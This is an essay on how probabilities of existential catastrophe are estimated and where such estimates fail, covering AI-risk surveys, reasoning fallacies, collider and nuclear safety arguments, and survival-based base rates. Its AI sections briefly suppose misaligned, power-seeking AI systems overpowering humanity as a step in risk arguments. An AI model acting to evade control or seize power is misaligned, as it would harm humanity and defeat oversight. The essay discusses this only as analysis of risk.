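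Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 per cent. Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty were 50 per cent or more. Their ordinary average was perhaps around 15 per cent. Their geometric mean, which is the 5,000th root of all 5,000 products multiplied together, was about 1.6 per cent, and Bates made this the headline estimate.

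Multiplying the probabilities of each step often gives a low total because later steps can't make up for an unlikely one. Four steps at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent give about 1.3 per cent, and adding a sixth step that is certain to happen doesn't change the total.

The probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is, not the geometric mean. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 30 per cent and an even chance that it is 0.1 per cent. The probability of catastrophe is then half of 30 plus half of 0.1, or about 15 per cent. The geometric mean is 1.7 per cent, and an insurer who used it to set premiums would expect to lose a lot of money. Bates's simulation, taken at face value, supports a credence of roughly 15 per cent. When the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart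 from sampling error, so being unsure about each step does not by itself lower the total probability.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that plausible assumptions imply many alien civilisations although nobody has seen one. The method suits that problem because the paradox depends on the difference between the average number of civilisations and the probability that there are none. In an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, which Bates quotes, God tosses a coin and makes either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so seeing none should not be surprising. In the AI case, by contrast, the quantity being averaged is already a probability.

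Bates accepted that people could dispute whether 1.6 per cent gave fair betting odds, and cared more about the spread than about any single figure. The spread helps in deciding what to investigate. One of the steps that best separated the high-risk simulations from the low-risk ones was whether a misbehaving AI would go on to overpower humanity. The survey's self-described experts gave that step an average probability of 76 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for all respondents. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about the corresponding premise. Better evidence about that step would do more to settle the argument than another overall estimate.

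The simulation also assumed that the steps were independent, and Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" where they are not. If two steps are either both 90 per cent likely or both 10 per cent likely, with an even chance of each, then each step has an average probability of 50 per cent. Multiplying those averages gives a 25 per cent chance that both steps happen, but the actual chance is 41 per cent. If whatever makes an AI system hard to align also makes it hard to contain, multiplying the averages will give too low a figure.

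### Too much detail and too many steps

A detailed story can make a danger seem more likely than it is. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen the next year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

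The answers can't both be right, because every case of an invasion followed by a suspension is also a case of a suspension. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is the *conjunction fallacy*. Students made the same mistake when they gave a probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

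The mistaken figure may have been 0.14 per cent rather than 0.47, because the forecasters who read about Poland may have thought of a real route to a suspension that the others had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for errors in both directions, since people may overrate events that fit a good story, underrate events that don't, or both. A vivid account of how a virus could spread to every country deserves some suspicion, as does a low estimate from someone who hasn't tried to think of a route.

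Writing down a number for each part seems to help. In another experiment, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at any age. The share fell to 25 per cent when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of those 100 men were over 55.

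Splitting a claim into many steps can cause the opposite error, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people multiply probabilities without properly assuming that the earlier stages have happened, forget that the outcome may be reached in other ways, and prefer middling numbers to extreme ones. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably not imagined how much several victories would change his view of Trump.

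Suppose a train with twenty carriages has a 1 in 2 chance of reaching its destination. If the first carriage arrives, the others almost certainly will too, so it would be a mistake to multiply a 1 in 2 chance for each carriage and conclude that the whole train has less than a 1 in a million chance of arriving.

The preference for middling numbers can distort the estimate just as much. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of 11 per cent, while ten at 98 per cent each give 82 per cent. It would be hard to justify choosing 80 over 98 per cent, or the reverse, for a step that nobody has studied.

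Yudkowsky had also used Kaufman as an example, because Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work by multiplying the probabilities of the steps involved. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, that he knew of only one serious route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He granted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as vividly as if one had seen them happen. He also pointed out that people often estimate what share of potential customers will complete a purchase by estimating each stage, and that this works better than guessing the overall rate. That is a fair point about sales, but a business can measure each stage and check the total afterwards, which nobody can do for extinction.

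The surveys on AI give some idea of how large the effect might be. The superforecasters' direct answer was about five times the product of their medians. For Bates's respondents the two figures were much closer, at 23.2 and 18.7 per cent. Nobody has shown that either direct answer is correct, so the gaps measure inconsistency, not error. Carlsmith also reduced his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He was trying to keep his numbers consistent, so the agreement between his two results is only a weak check.

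No rule fixes how many steps an argument should have. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) examines claims close to Carlsmith's, but it treats separately the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Including this claim as a seventh factor in the product would lower the final probability unless the claim's own probability, given the other premises, was 1.

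The choice of which outcome to split into conditions can matter even more. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's premises concern how to avoid a catastrophe, and suggests it might be better to ask how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state requires five conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of success is about 33 per cent. Someone could find those numbers as reasonable as Carlsmith's and conclude that the danger is much greater.

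Listing many routes to disaster can inflate the total probability in the same way, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give a 40 per cent chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the right figure for each route was 1 per cent, the total should have been just under 10 per cent.

Lists can also leave routes out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, using the example of a car that won't start. Students and experienced mechanics estimated how often the cause would lie in the battery, the fuel system and so on, with a last branch for "all other problems". Some of them saw a diagram with several branches missing. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have risen to include the missing causes, but they rose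 far too little, even among the mechanics. Splitting one branch into two also made its contents seem more important to participants.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the last branch of a fault tree, the one for all other problems: the missing causes don't come to mind, the categories are ambiguous, or people find the list credible as given. The first and last would also apply to lists of threats to humanity. Ord's table has a similar branch, the 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers. The experiments suggest that people who draw up such lists will tend to make that entry too small, but the results can't show whether 1 in 30 is too small or too large.

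### Climate change

Ord gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. The first steps of the pathway to extinction have excellent evidence, since scientists have measured the rise in carbon dioxide and the warming it causes. For humans to go extinct, the warming would also have to become extreme, food production would have to fail in cool regions as well as hot ones, people would have to be unable to adapt by moving or growing food in new ways, and no group large enough to recover could remain anywhere. Even if nobody can support those later steps, Ord's figure could still be right, because it also covers a collapse of civilisation without recovery.

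Climate change might instead do its worst damage by making other disasters more likely. If warming raised the chance of a full-scale nuclear war by one percentage point, it would add 1 in 5,000 to the total risk, given Ord's 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Warming would have to raise the chance of war by five points, as much as his entire estimate for such a war, to account for all of his 1 in 1,000 risk from climate change. If his estimate for war already includes wars that warming helps to start, counting them again under climate change would inflate the total. This argument also depends on the weak last step in the case for nuclear extinction.

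This calculation can't establish the right probability for climate change, but it makes the disagreement more precise. Someone who thinks 1 in 1,000 is too low can argue that warming makes war much more likely, that recovering from a war would be harder in a hotter world, or that there is another route to collapse, and each claim needs different evidence.

### Mechanism and correlation in medicine

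Medicine has a long-running debate about how much a causal explanation should count. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that, to establish that one thing causes another, researchers normally need both evidence of a correlation, such as a higher rate of lung cancer among smokers, and evidence of a mechanism by which smoking could produce the cancer. A correlation alone might come from chance or a third factor, and a plausible mechanism might have no overall effect because other processes cancel it out.

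Critics of the Russo–Williamson thesis argue that a strong enough correlation can establish a causal claim by itself. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths from childbed fever at a Vienna maternity clinic fell sharply once doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. He had no accepted explanation, since the germ theory of disease came later, but it seems harsh to say that he lacked good grounds for concluding that the washing prevented deaths. Defenders can reply that researchers need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not a full description of it. That makes the thesis easier to accept but also less demanding, because a good experiment may itself be evidence that there is a mechanism.

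Doctors have also been wrong to rely on a plausible mechanism. In the 1980s, many gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the reasonable theory that irregular beats lead to sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when researchers compared some of the most widely used ones with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

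A claim about human extinction can't fully meet the Russo–Williamson standard, because nobody can compare worlds in which humanity died out with worlds in which it didn't. The claim therefore has to depend more on the causal pathway than a medical claim would, and the pathway can't be checked by a trial like the one that exposed the mistake about heart drugs. Researchers can still look for correlations at single steps, for instance between harvest loss and the outbreak of war, or between a virus's mutations and how easily it spreads. The steps nearest to extinction are the hardest to study this way, and estimates of the total risk most often depend on them.

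## How low a detailed safety argument can push a probability

An engineer who studies the road bridge closely and finds nothing wrong might put its chance of collapse at one in a billion. That estimate is based on far more evidence than the driver's guess. But engineers misread drawings and misplace decimal points much more often than once in a billion reports, so nobody should accept the figure as stated. Physicists' arguments that an experiment can't destroy the Earth have the same problem, even though they are among the most detailed ever made about a danger to humanity.

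### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the experts' argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of the catastrophe has two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The product rule turns each part into a product, with the upright bar read as "given":

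P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Experts who calculate the risk supply only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound, because they have to assume that it is. Suppose they calculate one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, while the case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure.

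A proof that the catastrophe is impossible has the same limitation. It makes P(X | A) zero, but P(X) can still be above zero because the proof may contain a mistake.

The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very low. With the same chances of error, an estimate of 10 per cent would become 9.99 per cent. Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the argument nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion, even though a flaw could mean the experts had overestimated the risk, because almost any value of P(X | not A) will be higher than that. If experts had calculated that a catastrophe was almost certain, doubt would lower the estimate.

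### Theory, model and calculation

The rate at which journals retract papers is a rough guide to how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a large biomedical database that found a raw retraction rate of 6.3 in 100,000, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flaws go unnoticed. The comparison is loose because physics may have fewer errors than biomedicine, some retractions are for misconduct, and a paper with a serious flaw can still reach a true conclusion.

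To estimate the chance of a flaw in a particular argument, they divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. An astronomer who works out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes the law of gravity as the theory, models the positions and masses of the bodies involved, and then does the sums. If the chance of a slip in the sums doesn't depend on the theory or the model, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

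"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's laws are for most bridges. If each of the three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of failing.

Each kind of failure has happened to capable people. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, putting it at 20 to 40 million years, because he calculated it from the planet's heat and nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was adding to that heat. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

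Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give. Ord and colleagues think scientists do better, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest that each simple calculation has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake. A second team can catch such mistakes by repeating the calculations. This helps much less when the theory is faulty, as Kelvin's was, because correct arithmetic would still give the wrong answer.

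### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction against a record of outcomes, but engineers have made low estimates for machines that later failed. In 1975 a large study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used fault trees, of the kind Fischhoff and colleagues later tested on mechanics, to trace the ways a reactor could fail. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

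American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years was about 18 per cent, so the accident is evidence against the estimate but doesn't refute it. Worldwide, power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2011, and at least five cores had melted, including one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melt per 3,000 reactor-years. But the study didn't cover Chernobyl's design, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so the study's error may be smaller than the worldwide rate suggests.

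The estimates for the Space Shuttle differed far more. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, reported that guesses at the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about 39 per cent if the engineers' figure was right, and about 1 in a million if the managers' figure was right.

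The engineers' figure was also a judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with decisions about AI, notes that there were no large statistical trials, and that risk managers often have to extract probabilities from what experts tell them. The managers had no worked-out argument for 1 in 100,000 and were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000, whereas the reactor study, which had an unusually detailed argument, seems to have been wrong by less than a factor of ten.

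Two cases can't establish a rule, and neither tests a figure as low as one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues acknowledge, people can sometimes calculate very small probabilities correctly, or nobody could run a lottery. But a lottery's organisers design the process and can test it as often as they like.

### Particle colliders

Physicists use colliders to smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before two of these machines started up, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN in Geneva, critics asked whether the collisions could destroy the Earth. Three possibilities received most of the attention:

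- Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A collision might then create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

- A collision might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more of itself.

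- If space has extra dimensions, a collision might make a microscopic black hole, which could grow inside the Earth if it didn't evaporate.

The main evidence against all three comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Earth since it formed. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report by CERN's safety group, estimated that more than 3 × 10^22 of them had hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. That equals running the LHC's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times. Cosmic-ray collisions have repeated the programme about a billion times on the Sun and about 10^31 times across the visible universe. If such collisions made vacuum bubbles, the bubbles would have consumed much of the visible universe long ago.

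The comparison between cosmic rays and colliders is incomplete for strangelets and black holes. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so whatever it produces keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. Two beams that collide head-on can produce the same object moving slowly enough to stay. Physicists therefore had to add steps to the argument, and some of those steps were faulty.

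Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any slow strangelets these produced would end up in stars and make them explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how many such strangelets there can be. From this they put the chance of disaster below 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the bound.

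Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, based their safety argument partly on the Moon having survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, their first version included a bound on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 over RHIC's ten years, under one set of cautious assumptions, which they described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they refined the calculation and withdrew the reassurance, but still considered the theoretical case against strangelets sufficient. Kent adds that all these figures are upper bounds, so the true risk could be zero.

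Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different gap: the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They tried to correct for this using when the Earth formed. If catastrophes were common, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years, and that the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion a year.

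The repair may also be faulty. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* points out that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed, so we can't infer anything about the rate from the Earth's late formation. Kent's objection looks right for dangers that can only harm a planet once it exists, such as a strangelet made on its surface. These mistakes make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look modest for this kind of argument, though none of them shows that RHIC was dangerous.

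In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) built the safety argument for black holes in layers. Physicists expect microscopic black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth and the Sun, both of which have survived.

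The last layer covers black holes that are both stable and neutral. How fast one would grow depends on the distance below which gravity acts in the extra dimensions. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth within the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These are dense, burnt-out stars, and astronomers know they have lasted at least a billion years. The two ranges overlap, so the Earth is not in danger whatever the distance is.

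*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, describes weak points in this layer. Strong magnetic fields around neutron stars can slow incoming cosmic rays until their collisions are weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs are less dense, so some would not stop a neutral black hole, and some also have strong magnetic fields. The argument therefore depends largely on white dwarfs that are dense enough and have weak enough magnetic fields.

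Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, found that Giddings and Mangano had simplified their estimate of how many black holes the Earth would trap. For a 100 TeV collider, one simplification would have reduced the count to 50 to 70 per cent of the correct value. This error would understate the risk, but it hardly affects the conclusion, which depends on black holes growing slowly and on stars having survived.

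Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and Ellis and colleagues agreed. Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but thought the safety report should not be the final word. For illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which, with 6.5 billion people alive, requires the probability of destroying the Earth to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good basis for putting it so low without further argument.

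The LHC has since run for years without harm, so its collisions so far have not caused any quick catastrophe. Its record is weaker evidence against a slow one. Even in the theories where a stable black hole grows fastest, Sokolov and Pshirkov find that it would need at least about 100,000 years to consume the Earth.

### The guess inside the formula

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. That may be reasonable as a value of P(X | A), but as a credence in the disaster itself it leaves almost no room for error. Someone who allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails could hold that credence only if they put the probability of disaster below 10^−37 even if the argument does fail.

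But a critic can use this reasoning against Ord and his colleagues. In their example, P(X | not A) is a number with no explanation behind it, and it largely determines the answer. The table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
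| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A careful calculation can therefore end in a figure that mostly reflects a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that, for the LHC, people have very little idea what value to use. That supports their complaint that nobody had shown the risk to be acceptable, but it doesn't support any particular probability of disaster, such as one in a million.

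The formula is more useful for showing how much an argument can achieve. If a sound argument would make the catastrophe practically impossible, the first product is close to zero and

P(X) ≈ P(not A) × P(X | not A)

A safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can lower the probability someone gives to human extinction to no less than about a thousandth of what it would be if they learned of the flaw. That is usually roughly the probability they gave before hearing the argument. Someone who started at 1 in a million can therefore reach 1 in a billion, but someone who started at 1 in 100 can reach only 1 in 100,000.

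A causal pathway can help narrow P(X | not A). Kent lists what a strangelet disaster would require: strange matter must be stable, some small lumps of it must be negatively charged and long-lived, the collider must produce one, and the lump must survive slowing down and then start a runaway reaction. If the cosmic-ray argument failed, there would still be theoretical reasons to doubt the early steps. These reasons may be weak, but they are a better basis for an estimate than choosing 1 in 1,000 because it is a round number.

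Ord and colleagues also rely on causal mechanism when they answer the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof that it is safe can be perfect. They reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described particular ways it might cause harm.

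Ord and colleagues point out that further arguments can shrink the doubt about a safety argument. This answers another possible complaint, that the doubt can never go away. If one argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the chance of catastrophe if it fails is also 1 in 1,000, the doubt adds 1 in a million to the total probability of catastrophe. With a second independent argument that is equally reliable, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 1,000 when both fail, the amount added falls to 1 in a billion.

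Fully independent arguments are hard to find. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from an assumption they share. The chance that both fail is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they were independent. Kent warned of this problem for strangelets, because the evidence from the Moon and stars also depends on theoretical assumptions. If physicists are badly wrong about strange matter, they may also misinterpret the Moon's survival.

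In the black-hole argument, a shared principle could instead strengthen the case for safety. Black holes would lose their charge through a process similar to Hawking radiation, so if physicists were wrong about Hawking radiation, black holes might well keep their charge. The Earth and the Sun would then stop any black holes that cosmic rays produce, and the survival of both would be good evidence of safety. Sokolov and Pshirkov doubt that the two processes must fail together, because Hawking radiation depends on the black hole's horizon in a way that the loss of charge doesn't. If Hawking radiation can fail while black holes still lose their charge, the argument needs the dense stars.

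The people who make the arguments can also share a bias. Mangano helped to write both the black-hole analysis and the CERN safety report that relied on it. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each criticise the other's work. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* observes that researchers often drop a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right, which saves time in everyday work but is reckless if the hypothesis is that an experiment will destroy the planet.

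Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. Even with a 90 per cent chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance would raise the probability in their example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos laboratory, judged this very unlikely (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule it out. The first bomb test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

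Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report the following year. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. They estimated how fast fusion would release energy, using assumptions that favoured ignition, and found that the hot air would always lose energy faster as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes them as adding that, with much larger bombs, hot electrons would pass energy to light and cool the air even more. In the 1950s, experimenters at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

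This argument is convincing without assigning a probability, because it shows that an essential step in the pathway fails even on pessimistic assumptions. Its strength depends on how large the margin of losses over gains is relative to the likely error. The Castle Bravo designers also knew a great deal about nuclear reactions, yet their estimate was too low by a factor of about two to four. An error of that size could have undermined a narrow margin. Wiescher and Langanke note that the margin shrinks at very high temperatures. Kent records that the 1946 report recommended more work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

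The figures that people attached to this danger are much less convincing. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a number in the 1946 report. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Fotedar, Owusu Boamah and McCrea (2024), in *P4 2 Atmospheric Ignition*, calculated a probability of about 8.5 × 10^−50 for the 1945 test. This can only be a value of P(X | A), because the chance of a mistake in a short paper is far greater.

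Teller's argument was for danger, and it was wrong. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he had reportedly made calculations suggesting that a bomb could start runaway fusion. The same formula applies if A now means that the argument for danger is sound. Suppose a colleague in 1942 thought ignition had a 90 per cent chance if Teller was right and a 1 in a million chance if he wasn't, and gave him a 1 in 10 chance of being right. She would have put the chance of catastrophe at about 9 per cent. If she then found a mistake in Teller's calculation, her estimate would have dropped to 1 in a million, the chance she already gave ignition if he was wrong. Finding the mistake would not have shown that the bomb was safe, but the comparison of heat gained and lost gave a separate reason to think so.

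Doubt about an argument for danger usually changes a probability much less than doubt about an argument for safety. Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 30 because of a single argument, and would put it at 1 in 10,000 without that argument. If they come to think the argument is as likely to be wrong as right, their estimate falls only to about 1 in 60. It would fall to 1 in 3,000 only if they were more than 99 per cent sure that the argument was unsound.

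## What base rates can and cannot support

A record of past events sometimes supports a low probability of extinction with far less theory than the safety arguments for colliders, which depend on long chains of physical reasoning. For example, without knowing how a volcano or a disease might kill everyone, we can see that none has done so in some 200,000 years.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

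Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned that observation into a limit on the natural risk. Suppose the chance of extinction from natural causes is *m* in each year and has always been the same. The chance of getting through 200,000 years is then (1 − *m*)^200,000, which for small *m* is very nearly

P(surviving 200,000 years) ≈ e^(−200,000*m*)

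where e is about 2.718. If *m* is 1 in 87,000, the exponent is −2.3 and the chance of surviving this long is about 10 per cent. If *m* is 1 in 14,000, the exponent is −14.3 and the chance is below one in a million. Since humanity did survive, the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. A longer record gives a tighter limit.

| Record of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving it | The same risk per century | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
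|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10 per cent is the chance of surviving if the risk is 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is 1 in 87,000. After taking survival into account, someone who began with even odds between that rate and 1 in a million should think the higher rate about 11 per cent likely. Someone who began 99 per cent sure of the higher rate should still be about 92 per cent sure of it.

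Humanity's survival so far is also much stronger evidence against high extinction rates than for one low rate over another. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is 98 per cent, and at 1 in 10 billion it is practically 100 per cent. The record can therefore justify a claim that the natural risk is below 1 in 870 per century, but a claim of 1 in a billion needs other evidence.

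The limit is very useful because it applies to all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. A list of hazards can be incomplete without its readers noticing, as Fischhoff and colleagues found with mechanics. But the limit covers only extinction. Civilisation did not exist for most of those 200,000 years, so humanity's survival is no evidence about the chance of a collapse without recovery. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, quotes a passage in which Ord accepts that the fossil record makes extinction from a natural pandemic unlikely, and attributes most of the remaining risk to permanent collapse. Thorstad objects that Ord gives no real argument for a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a collapse, and he is right that the survival record can't supply one.

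If the natural risk has changed over time, the limit applies to its average, and a rise during the last century would hardly affect an average over 2,000 centuries. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the estimate ignores how old threats might interact with modern civilisation's fragile systems. Aeroplanes can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one valley, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this but point out that the old limit is still useful. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on the tightest limit in the table, even though modern medicine lowers it.

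### Whether survival is a biased sample

*Survivor bias*, which Tegmark and Bostrom raised as a problem with the Earth's record, also affects humanity's record, because only survivors can look back on it. If people needed 200,000 years to develop science, anyone able to date a fossil would look back on 200,000 years of survival, whether the yearly risk of extinction was 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000.

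Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species might take to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, the chance of this happening is the same every year. The bias is then small, and correcting for it raises the limits by less than a factor of two, even if the change would normally take billions of years. This is because in a dangerous world, only species that develop early survive to study their past. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million. Very few species will develop science, but those that do will do so after about 1,000 years, so their records will be short. A species with a 200,000-year record can therefore infer that its world is probably not that dangerous.

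This reply fails if science always takes the same long time to develop, because then no species can develop it early and a long survival record is uninformative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible. A species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. If we allow for that much luck, they see little reason to rule out developing science early by luck. They also tried a model in which several steps must happen in order before science develops. The model needs about 16 steps for a species with a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 14,000 to expect a survival record as long as ours. With that many steps, the chance of developing science within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion.

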